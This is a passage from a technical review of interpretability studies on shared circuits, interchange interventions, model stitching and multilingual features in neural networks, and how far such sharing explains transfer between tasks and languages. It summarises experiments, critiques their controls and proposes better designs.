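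These percentages measure improvement over the damaged score, not the share of the lost score that the model recovered. A score that fell from 50 to 10 and then rose to 18.4 would count as an 84% improvement. Freezing any component also limits how much a model can change, and a model that changes less usually forgets less. Many of the important components were MLP blocks, which hold a large part of a transformer's weights. A convincing version of this experiment would freeze the same number of weights in components that the tasks do not share, and check that the model still learns the first task equally well.

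Such a control is even more important because the size of a change cannot show which changes caused the damage. The layers that changed most, roughly the last tenth, were mostly not the ones that mattered most for the task.

### Why one study found help and the other harm

The two results are compatible if sharing affects how strongly two tasks interact and the errors on the two tasks determine whether the interaction helps, as in the one-step formula for gradient descent. For example, training on subtraction can make a model better at lining up digits, which addition also requires. Sentiment classification and translation may use the same MLP blocks to read a sentence, but the first must output a label and the second a French sentence. Training on sentiment classification can then push the shared components away from what translation needs.

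The training schedules also differed. Cai and colleagues trained on both tasks throughout, so whenever subtraction made short additions worse, later addition problems could correct the damage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one task without further training on the other. The models they fine-tuned also already had abilities to lose, while the small transformers started from random weights. Any of these differences could have determined whether training on one task helped or harmed the other, even for the same pair of tasks. Training the small transformers on addition first and then subtraction would show how much the schedule matters.

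This account explains the direction of the results better than their size. If more sharing generally produced a larger effect, similar tasks with more overlap should have gained more, but in Llama-2-7B they did not. One reason may be that counting edges gives crucial and minor ones equal weight.

### Heads that a network learned from brackets

Transfer can also come from material that looks nothing like the later task. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on ordinary web text. In the most useful strings, every opening bracket had a matching closing one, but pairs of different types could cross, as in "([)]". In a 160-million-parameter model, 500 steps on brackets before 10,000 steps on text lowered prediction error on text, improved grammar, and did better than 500 extra steps on text. Random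 strings made the later model worse, and imitation bracket strings that kept only short-range statistics helped less than real ones. In a billion-parameter model, training on brackets first gave the same prediction error with 33% fewer tokens in total.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the model reused attention heads it had acquired for brackets. After the bracket training, they searched for the half of its heads that could best predict brackets without the other half. They then trained the whole model on text, and afterwards replaced the output of every head outside the bracket half with its average. This reduced model did better at text prediction and grammar judgments than a model that kept only the other half of the heads, or a random half. It did worse than the full model, so the other heads had become useful too.

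The heads that mattered for brackets therefore still mattered for language, but this does not show that they caused the improvement. Some heads may become important whatever the model learns first, perhaps because of their position in the network. This could be tested with a model trained first on strings whose second half repeats the first, since that training did not improve the prediction of text. If the heads that mattered for repetition mattered just as much for language, the reuse of heads could not explain why training on brackets helped.

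The benefits of bracket training also extended beyond the shared heads. Training on brackets improved morphology (the correct forms of words), yet removing the other heads harmed morphology more than it harmed syntax and meaning, which suggests that morphology relied more on heads outside the bracket circuit. On some individual grammar tests, models that had never seen brackets did better than those trained on them.

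Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, intervened more directly. They trained models on simple computer-generated tasks, then copied only the attention weights or only the MLP weights into a new model and gave the rest random values. All the weights could change in later training, so the experiment varied only what the model inherited. The table shows the accuracy of small models on a retrieval task that required finding the value paired with a given key among 30 pairs. A model with no earlier training scored 11.3%.

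| First trained on | All weights copied | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Tracking a stack of items | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing a sequence | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |

Attention weights from a model trained on copying were very useful by themselves, but adding the MLP weights from the same model cancelled most of the benefit. Positive and negative transfer can come from different parts of one network, and a single overlap score for the whole network would combine the two effects. When the model was trained on brackets instead, neither set of weights helped without the other.

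Jiang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Shuffling the useful attention weights within each layer, which preserves their overall scale, reduced retrieval accuracy from 98.9% to 17.2%. The benefit came from heads that concentrated on a few tokens, but training a new model to concentrate its attention in the same way did not reproduce it, so the model had to inherit particular attention patterns.

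For web text, however, copying only the MLP weights worked best, including on a test of grammar. Copying only the attention weights worked best for computer code without comments. The web text result complicates Hu and colleagues' explanation, because they removed only attention heads and so could not detect a contribution from the MLP blocks. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because the models that Jiang and colleagues trained on web text had first learned to sort and combine sequences, not to match brackets.

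The part of the network that transfers the benefit of earlier training seems to depend on the later task. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that attention layers transferred it most consistently for algorithmic tasks. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found that attention weights also kept most of the benefit when the later task was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Discarding the MLP weights there reduced the harm from too much earlier training.

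### Attention to the same words is not enough

A machine translation study adds to the evidence that overlap in effects is more informative than overlap in attention. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) examines words that a model can translate correctly only by using context. For example, the German for "it" depends on the gender of the noun "it" refers to. The researchers forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on the relevant context and measured how much the model's accuracy changed.

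One study of the language model EuroLLM 1.7B counted the attention heads that two translation problems shared. The first count included heads that already attended strongly to the relevant words, and the second included heads that raised accuracy when forced to attend to those words. For choosing the right gender, different target languages shared many heads by the first count but far fewer by the second. For translating auxiliaries, such as "did" standing in for a verb that the translation must spell out, they shared many by both counts.

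The researchers compared this with an earlier training study, *You Are What You Train* (2025), which replaced ordinary training examples with examples rich in one of these problems. According to Maka and colleagues, training on auxiliaries in one language helped with auxiliaries in others. There was very little transfer between languages for the other problems, and none from one kind of problem to another. The count based on accuracy fits these results better than attention alone, which would have predicted substantial transfer for gender.

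The comparison covers only a handful of problems, and the accuracy effects for two of them, formality and inflection, were not statistically significant. Maka and colleagues also leave open whether training changes the heads they identified. Still, the result agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that in string tasks, transfer tracked the importance of heads but not their attention patterns. Redundancy among heads may be one reason for this difference. Some heads in the translation model attended strongly to the right words, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers directed that attention elsewhere, presumably because other heads supplied the same information.

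### Preventing the sharing

To establish causation, an experimenter would have to prevent two tasks from sharing a circuit during training, keep everything else equal and see whether transfer disappears. The closest existing experiment is in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), which gave each of two languages its own copy of some layers during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on a task in English and tested it in the other language. Performance got worse as the languages shared fewer layers, and fell to chance when they had separate word embeddings and separate copies of the bottom six layers.

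*How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), which describes the same experiment, adds that fine-tuning changed only the layers that the languages shared, so the failure probably arose earlier. With separate lower layers, the two languages may have reached the shared layers in incompatible forms, and what those layers learned from English then didn't help with the other language. Sharing was necessary in this setup, but the experiment separated whole layers, so it doesn't show which shared components mattered.

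A better experiment would separate only the components thought to carry the transfer. Separating everything would be uninformative, because two networks with no weights in common cannot affect each other. For addition and subtraction, the experiment could start from a checkpoint at which the network can do short additions but not yet long ones. The experimenter would use ablation to find the heads that both operations depend on, then continue training in three ways.

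| Version | What happens to the heads |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both operations use and change all the heads |
| Shared heads separated | Each operation gets its own copy of the heads that both depend on |
| Other heads separated | Each operation gets its own copy of equally many other heads in the same layers |

The copies would start out identical, and each problem would still pass through the same number of heads. Training on addition or subtraction would change only that operation's copy. In both separated versions, the copied heads would learn from one operation instead of two, so the comparison would account for the harm that separation causes in general. The comparison would also need many runs with different starting weights.

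If long addition failed only when the shared heads were separated, those heads would be a cause of the transfer. If it failed equally in both separated versions, the disruption from separating heads would be enough to explain the failure. If it succeeded in both, either the shared heads were unnecessary or the network had started to share others, which new ablation maps could check. If the two copies still resembled each other after the separation but transfer disappeared, it must have depended on the operations using the same weights, not merely on similar representations.

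The same design could test whether shared components also cause harmful transfer. If they do, giving sentiment classification and translation separate copies of the components they share should protect translation more than giving them separate copies of other components.

An experimenter could also try to create sharing, for example by steering a model to use the same heads for addition and the copying task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) shows that attention can be steered during training. Some of its small transformers made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned their task in under 1,000 once the researchers biased every head towards the correct attention pattern. If addition and copying came to depend on the same heads and long addition still did not improve, sharing would not be sufficient for transfer.

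## Testing whether one task can use another's internal states

Counting shared components shows which parts of a network two tasks both use, but not whether those parts hold the same kind of information for each task. A more direct test is to take an internal state the network computed for one task, insert it into a run of the other, and measure how the output changes. Two states are functionally interchangeable if each can replace the other and the output changes as we would expect if the tasks shared a computation.

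### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention starts from a hypothesis about what a state represents. For example, the hypothesis might be that a language model answers questions such as "what month is two months after April?" by representing the starting month and the number of months separately, then adding them. A researcher can test this in four steps.

1. Run the model on the target prompt, "two months after April". The correct answer is June.
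2. Run it on a source prompt, "six months after October", and store the state at one layer and token position.
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the part of the state that should hold the starting month with the same part of the stored state.
4. Compare the new answer with the prediction. Two months after October is December.

December is not the correct answer to either prompt, so a model that gives it has probably combined the month from the source prompt with the number from the target prompt. Activation patching makes the same replacement but usually measures only how much the model's preference for the original answer falls. This test requires the model to switch to a specific new answer, predicted in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

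The third step is the hardest, because a single unit rarely holds a single piece of information. Imagine a layer with two units that stores month m and number n as

state = m·(0.6, 0.8) + n·(0.8, −0.6).

The state is (4, 2) for April and two, and (10.8, 4.4) for October and six. Copying only the first unit from the October state into the April state gives (10.8, 2), or roughly month 8 and number 7.4, so both the month and the number have changed. The researcher should instead copy the state's position along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which encodes the month. This gives (7.6, 6.8), or month 10 and number 2, as intended.

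Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. If R is a table whose columns are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the swap is

new state = target state + R(Rᵀ·source state − Rᵀ·target state).

The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only R, to make the predicted answers more likely over many pairs of prompts. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs.

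### One adder for months, weekdays and sums

The months example comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied alignment search to Llama-3.1-8B. Their four tasks involved months, weekdays, 24-hour times and ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100. For each task, they learned separate subspaces for the two inputs and the answer, each with up to 16 dimensions.

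In all four tasks, the MLP block of layer 18 seems to combine the two inputs at the last token of the prompt. Just before this block, swapping either input of a months, weekdays or hours question gave the predicted answer over 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer had become reliable.

Two tasks could use the same block for different calculations, so the researchers also swapped answer states between tasks. If the model treats August as 8 and adds 6, its state should resemble the state for "6 + 8 =". Putting that sum's state into a months prompt should then make the model answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months they did so about as often as the model normally answers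 correctly. Swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases. For example, the state from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14 or 114. These swaps never made the model more likely to name a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both correspond to March. It evidently adds ordinary numbers first and converts the result to a month later.

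Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to add by moving around a circle, although its circular arrangement of months and weekdays would suggest that it does. At the last token, the researchers could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP block. They selected the neurons that write most strongly into the answer subspace for addition. By the same criterion, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Groups of neurons track the sum in different ways. Two of them, for example, respond to whether it is odd or even, and removing those two shifted probability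 from the right answer to its neighbours.

Both the swaps and the ablations support premise 1, so the evidence for it is strong. However, this evidence comes from one model and from questions that only count forwards.

### Little overlap, but usable states

A later experiment on similar tasks found much less overlap. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar used nine cycles: weekdays, months, clock positions, letters of the alphabet, musical notes, digits, chess files, compass bearings and seasons. The model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this well enough for further analysis on every cycle except compass bearings and seasons.

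For each cycle, the researchers looked for a circuit in one layer, meaning the smallest set of MLP neurons that kept at least 80% of the layer's MLP contribution to the correct answer when they zeroed the rest. The median Jaccard index between two cycles' circuits was only 0.122. The circuits were not very robust, since only three of the seven still reached 80% on reworded prompts.

They then tested whether one cycle's circuit could supply states to another cycle. Suppose months are the donor and weekdays the target. The researchers ran a weekday prompt with the months circuit's neurons set to zero, then filled those neurons with activations from a months prompt at a similar point in its cycle. Wednesday is two steps into a week that starts on Monday, and the nearest match is April, three steps into the year. Success depends on the margin, the lead of the correct answer's score over the best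 wrong answer's:

restoration = (margin after filling − margin after zeroing) / (original margin − margin after zeroing).

If the margin fell from 4 to 1 and then rose to 3, the restoration would be 2/3. Restoration was 0.651 higher when the donor prompt involved the same move as the target, such as one step forwards, than when it involved a different move (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838, over 42 ordered pairs of cycles). The activations therefore carry information about the move in a form that affects results on other cycles.

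In the same experiment, the researchers also compared the matching donor with the average of three controls: the wrong-move donor, a donor half a cycle away and a random set of neurons. Its advantage was then only 0.252. If both figures cover the same cases, the matching donor beat the last two controls by an average of only about 0.05. Much of the 0.651 advantage over the wrong-move donor may therefore come from wrong moves misleading the model, rather than from right moves supplying something that other activations lack. The wrong move was also usually two steps backwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the activations distinguish one step forwards from two.

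Finer measures of similarity did not predict which pairs of cycles would repair each other best. Desai and Pendharkar estimated how each circuit moves a representation around its circle and scored how similar these movements were between two circuits. The score had a correlation of 0.031 with the strength of repair, and neuron overlap predicted repair about as poorly.

The low overlap does not necessarily contradict the 28 shared neurons in Llama. Desai and Pendharkar kept only cases in which zeroing the donor's neurons had a noticeable effect on the target's margin, so the target must have used some of those neurons even though its own circuit left most of them out. As with the word-copying circuits, the search may have picked different members of a redundant group, whereas Feucht and colleagues kept every neuron that wrote strongly enough into the answer subspace. Short steps may also rely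 on attention heads that advance any ordered item by one. Earlier research found such heads in several models, but a search limited to MLP neurons would miss them. The two studies also used different models. Desai and Pendharkar did test a version of Llama-3.1-8B, but it gave only ten usable comparisons, too few to settle the matter.

### From one context to another

Arithmetic tasks are an easy place to look for a shared mechanism because they have obvious steps in common. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for a shared mechanism in how models keep facts from different contexts separate. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Other prompts replace the painting with a belief, a past time or a hypothetical situation.

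The researchers used alignment search to find a subspace that switches the model's answer from the real colour to the colour in one of these contexts. They then used the same subspace, without further training, on the other contexts. In Qwen2.5-3B it switched the answer every time in the context it was trained on and 81% to 85% of the time in the others. A random subspace with the same eight dimensions did so 28% to 38% of the time. To compare models, they rescaled the results:

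transfer index = (success on other contexts − success of a random subspace) / (success on the training context − success of a random subspace).

The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, which the researchers added afterwards.

The random baseline can be much higher. In another test on Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along a single random direction switched the answer 58% of the time, presumably because even a random swap can transfer some information about the colour.

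Two contexts can also share internals at some tokens in a prompt but not at others. Steele and colleagues compared a character's current and earlier beliefs about a colour. At the token that holds the colour, a subspace learned for one belief worked at least 90% as well for the other. But at the token where the model selects which belief to report, a subspace learned for one had no effect on the other. The model seems to store both colours in the same format and use separate signals to choose between them.

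Whether a swap between two domains works may also depend on the kind of question asked. In one experiment, the prompt included a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on one subspace always changed the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reported but never the person it chose. Intervening on another always changed the person, and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B. These experiments used short template sentences, so it is unclear how far the results extend to ordinary text.

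### Joining two networks

When one network performs both tasks, a state from one task already has the right format for the same layer in the other. States passed between separate networks need to be translated. Model stitching does this with a small trained map from the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. The two networks are usually considered compatible at that layer if the stitched network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

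Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks can pass this test with almost nothing in common. They stitched a network trained only on plain patches of colour into one trained to recognise grey digits, and trained the map between them to turn each colour into a digit. They also replaced the first network with artificial data, made by choosing a random point for each class and scattering examples around it. The table gives the best result for each combination.

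| Sender | Receiver trained on | Accuracy when stitched | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for plain colours | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Network for photographs | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random clusters | Photographs | 100% | 76.1% |

Colours contain no information about the shapes of digits, so the two networks cannot be using the same features. Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked because the senders' classes already formed well-separated clusters. The map only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label, and a linear map can usually do that for ten clusters in a layer with hundreds of units. Accuracy fell when the researchers scattered the random examples more widely, which made the clusters harder to separate. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled every digit as the next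 one up.

A failed stitch is also inconclusive. The photograph network did poorly when stitched into the early layers of the birdsong network, but Smith and colleagues note that a poor result generally doesn't show whether no suitable map exists or training failed to find one.

The usual training objective is part of the problem because it rewards only the final answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this can produce states very different from any the receiver normally has. Stitching could even rate a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Training the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations avoided this. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says this objective may be too strict, since it also penalises differences that don't affect later layers. It proposes training the stitched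 network to imitate the receiver's activations from the join to the second-last layer.

Another approach keeps most of the receiver's own state. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learned a rotation for each network and swapped only a chosen part of the rotated states. The swaps ran in both directions, and the worse direction counted as the result. In small recurrent networks that counted objects, ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, whereas two-way swaps needed about four dimensions. Grant explains that stitching replaces the receiver's whole state, so the map needs to find only one state that works for each answer. The map can also use activity in the sender that doesn't affect the sender's own behaviour.

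Grant used the stricter method on networks trained for different tasks. One task was to reproduce the number of objects shown, another was to give the remainder after dividing that number by four, and a third was to give the number rounded to a multiple of three. Grant could swap a single number-like state between runs of the same network. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less successful, so the networks did not encode numbers in quite the same way. This does not show that one network trained on all three tasks would keep three separate codes.

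### When the map does the work

A sufficiently powerful map can also create agreement within a single network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map aligns the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that every layer has states that produce each possible output. The map can then recover the original input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and replace the state with one that produces the required output.

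The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested whether Pythia language models keep track of the order of names in indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the circuit studies. With a non-linear map, swaps gave the predicted name essentially every time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

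If the map is too flexible, the test can find sharing everywhere. Restricting the map to linear subspaces helps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction has no principled basis, because networks may encode some information non-linearly. A test that is too restrictive can therefore miss real sharing.

This objection applies less to the experiments within a single language model than to stitching. Feucht and colleagues learned one linear subspace from sums and another from months, then combined the two without ever training on swaps between tasks. Because no map was trained to turn 14 into February, that correspondence must come from the model itself. Steele and colleagues tested their subspaces on contexts not used in training. A method that can fit almost anything should do badly on such tests unless the tasks have something in common.

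Even a linear swap can activate a pathway that the network could use but normally doesn't, and Grant acknowledges that the two-way method cannot fully exclude this. Ablation is a useful check, and the experiment in which Feucht and colleagues zeroed the 28 neurons strengthens their case.

### Parts found in one domain and tested in another

A simpler approach is to identify important neurons in one domain and test whether they matter in another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied this to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. For each of six domains, including law, science and finding security flaws in code, they trained a detector to predict from neuron activity whether a model's answer was wrong. The training method forced each detector to rely on few neurons.

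The detectors were measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a wrong answer above a right one. Across five language models, the average AUC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 in a new one. Detectors transferred better between law and science, with AUCs of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some detectors did worse than chance. In one model, the code detector had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity associated with errors in code was associated with correct answers to moral questions.

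Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucinations involve different neurons in different domains. However, their experiment tests hallucination detectors rather than swapping internal states between domains, and the neurons do not seem to cause the errors. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Retraining a detector on the same domain with a different random seed also changed which neurons were selected, with an average Jaccard index of only 0.467 between the sets. A shared cause of errors could exist elsewhere in the network and affect different neurons in each domain.

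Neurons chosen for their effects have transferred better. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each component contributes to a correct final answer, taking the whole written solution into account. They used competition mathematics problems to find components that contribute in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then amplified those components' activations on other tests. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1% on school mathematics and from 11.6% to 21.3% on programming problems. Amplifying components found with the programming problems raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 21.1% to 22.7%, a small gain from a score close to chance.

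The features also mattered in the domain where the researchers found them. Setting the most important ones to zero lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. Zeroing the important features lowered the score on a test of general instructions by only 1.3 points, so they did not matter for everything, unlike the MLP blocks that appear in almost every circuit.

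The programming result is the most interesting for transfer between domains, but it is hard to interpret. A model specialised in mathematics that solves only 11.6% of programming problems may be failing for simple reasons, such as not giving its answer in the expected form, and stronger activations might correct that without improving its reasoning. Amplification also strengthens the second task's own information rather than replacing it. It can therefore show that the same neurons are useful in both domains, but not that a state from one would work in the other.

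Li and colleagues also amplified the same neurons, without searching for them again, in a version of the model that had been further trained to reason at length. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 60.6% to 63.8%. The neurons apparently remained useful after the extra training, as one would expect if fine-tuning builds on existing mechanisms.

### Shared use without transfer

A successful swap shows that two tasks use the same kind of state when the model runs, but not that training on one task improved the other. None of the swap experiments trained a model on one task and tested whether it improved on another.

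The months task illustrates why training on one task may not help another that shares its mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the wrong answer to questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from a question the model had got wrong into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) 63% of the time. The shared addition mechanism had usually worked, and the mistake came later, when the model had to convert 30 into June. More practice at addition would do little to fix these errors, because addition never requires that conversion.

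Swapping internal states between two versions of a model could test for transfer more directly. Suppose fine-tuning on addition improved answers about months. A researcher could run the same question about months through the original and fine-tuned models, then replace only the part of the original's state that holds the sum with the same part from the fine-tuned model. If the original then answered as well as the fine-tuned model, the gain must have passed through the shared sum. If its answers did not improve, either the gain came from elsewhere or fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes sums. Repeating the swap on ordinary addition prompts could check whether the encoding had changed.

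## Shared features across languages

Languages are a good test of the shared-internals explanation because translations provide pairs of inputs with the same meaning, and because transfer between languages is common. A multilingual model fine-tuned on labelled English sentences can often label French or Hindi sentences too, which researchers call zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

The usual explanation is that early layers convert the words of a particular language into features for meaning and grammar, middle layers process those features in much the same way for every language, and late layers convert the result into words in the output language. If this is correct, training on English can improve middle layers that also process other languages.

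### Swapping the concept, the operation or the language

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with about 30 million features. They then traced which features influenced each answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three.

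The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

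These swaps support premise 1, since features from English prompts worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, so they may have less effect in ordinary use than in the swaps. Lindsey and colleagues also chose this example from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

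"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how common shared features are, using paragraphs on many topics and Claude's translations of them into French and Chinese. It recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each version, then calculated the Jaccard index of the two sets of active features for each pair of languages at each layer. It compared this with the index for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, to account for features that respond to almost any text. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Similar spelling cannot explain the increase in those pairs, because Chinese does not share an alphabet with English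 or French.

### Grammar in many languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for shared features of number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in 23 languages. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for all 23 languages. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from middle-layer activations. They then estimated which sparse autoencoder features influenced the probe most.

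The 32 most influential features for a concept overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was about the same in both models for most concepts, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training.

Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the average accuracy of the probes in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a few features carried most of the information. This ablation shows which features the probes use, but the model may use others when it writes. The researchers therefore also changed single features while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often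 switched the translation to another tense, gender or number and rarely affected the other concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough, and extreme activations sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how one of these concepts reaches the output of Gemma 2B. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have" in English and between their Spanish equivalents. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 wrote the subject's number (singular or plural) along a single direction, and neurons in later MLP blocks read it. One of those neurons promoted plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

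They found this direction using only English sentences. Adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it when the subject was plural made the model prefer singular verbs. The circuits differed in that Spanish relied more on a later MLP block, which contained some neurons specific to languages other than English. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct verb form in Spanish but reversed it only for plural subjects.

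English and Spanish are related languages that both mark agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models. It measured how much each attention head mattered for choosing the right verb form, then correlated the resulting maps between languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, which differed from those of languages whose verbs stay the same. English falls in between, because it changes the verb in "she speaks" but not in "we speak". Its map became more like those of the first group when the verb had to change.

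Sharing therefore seems to depend on whether two languages require the same operation. If so, training on verb agreement should transfer best between languages that have it, but Gidi and colleagues did not train the models further to test this.

### Whether sharing and transfer grow together

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, tracked sharing and transfer between languages during the pretraining of BLOOM, a multilingual model, at three sizes. At each checkpoint, they identified the 50 units that carried the most information about a grammatical property in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples of two tasks, labeling words by part of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in other languages. Across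 languages and checkpoints, a language's overlap with English correlated with performance in that language at 0.53 to 0.72.

The general quality of the checkpoints could explain much of this. In each of the two smaller models, one checkpoint had almost no overlap and performed close to randomly in other languages, but its performance in English had also deteriorated. A checkpoint that is bad at everything will have low overlap and low transfer whether or not one depends on the other. The largest model had no such collapse, and its average overlap did not correlate significantly with its average transfer. With only four checkpoints, even a real relationship would have been hard to detect. Comparing languages within a single checkpoint would be a better test because it would hold general quality constant.

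*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that representations in three multilingual models began as language-specific and gradually converged across languages. After this convergence, researchers could use neurons identified from Spanish text to steer predictions in other languages.

Small artificial models allow more control. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about two million parameters on facts about when and where invented people were born and died. Each fact appeared in one or both of two artificial languages. All the models could recall facts in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers measured how unified the representations were by calculating

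unification = average over facts of (similarity between languages) / (similarity within one language).

This score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Early in training, it also predicted which models would eventually transfer well. But the share of facts that appeared in both languages also correlated strongly with accuracy, and could have raised both the score and the accuracy.

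Another experiment changed the data without adding such facts. In the original data, some cities and years appeared more often in one language than in the other, much as Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Early in training, a model can lower its error by using the language as a clue to the answer, which makes it more likely to represent the languages separately. Adding other facts that evened out the frequencies improved recall across languages, while adding the same number of facts that increased the imbalance made it worse. This is good evidence that the data affects both unification and transfer, although it doesn't show that the data affects transfer through unification. Unification can also be partial, as in one model that recalled years perfectly in the other language but not cities.

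### Forcing representations together

If similar representations cause transfer, making them more similar should increase transfer. Researchers usually try this with extra training, called alignment, that moves a sentence's representation closer to that of its translation and further from those of other sentences. An early study, *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020), found no overall improvement under a stricter evaluation, and switching to a better pretrained model helped more than any alignment method.

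Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had more success. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in five languages to pick out details such as dates and places in spoken commands, then tested them in 15 others. In some runs, they alternated this training with training that aligned a middle layer's representations of English sentences and their translations in five of the test languages. They measured alignment by how often they could use a sentence's representation to identify its translation among other sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrongly labelled details and have a maximum of 100.

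| Model | Translations identified | F1, all 15 test languages | F1, the 5 aligned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4% | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3, with alignment | 73.2% | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.9% | 53.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, with alignment | 20.5% | 55.3 | 46.5 |

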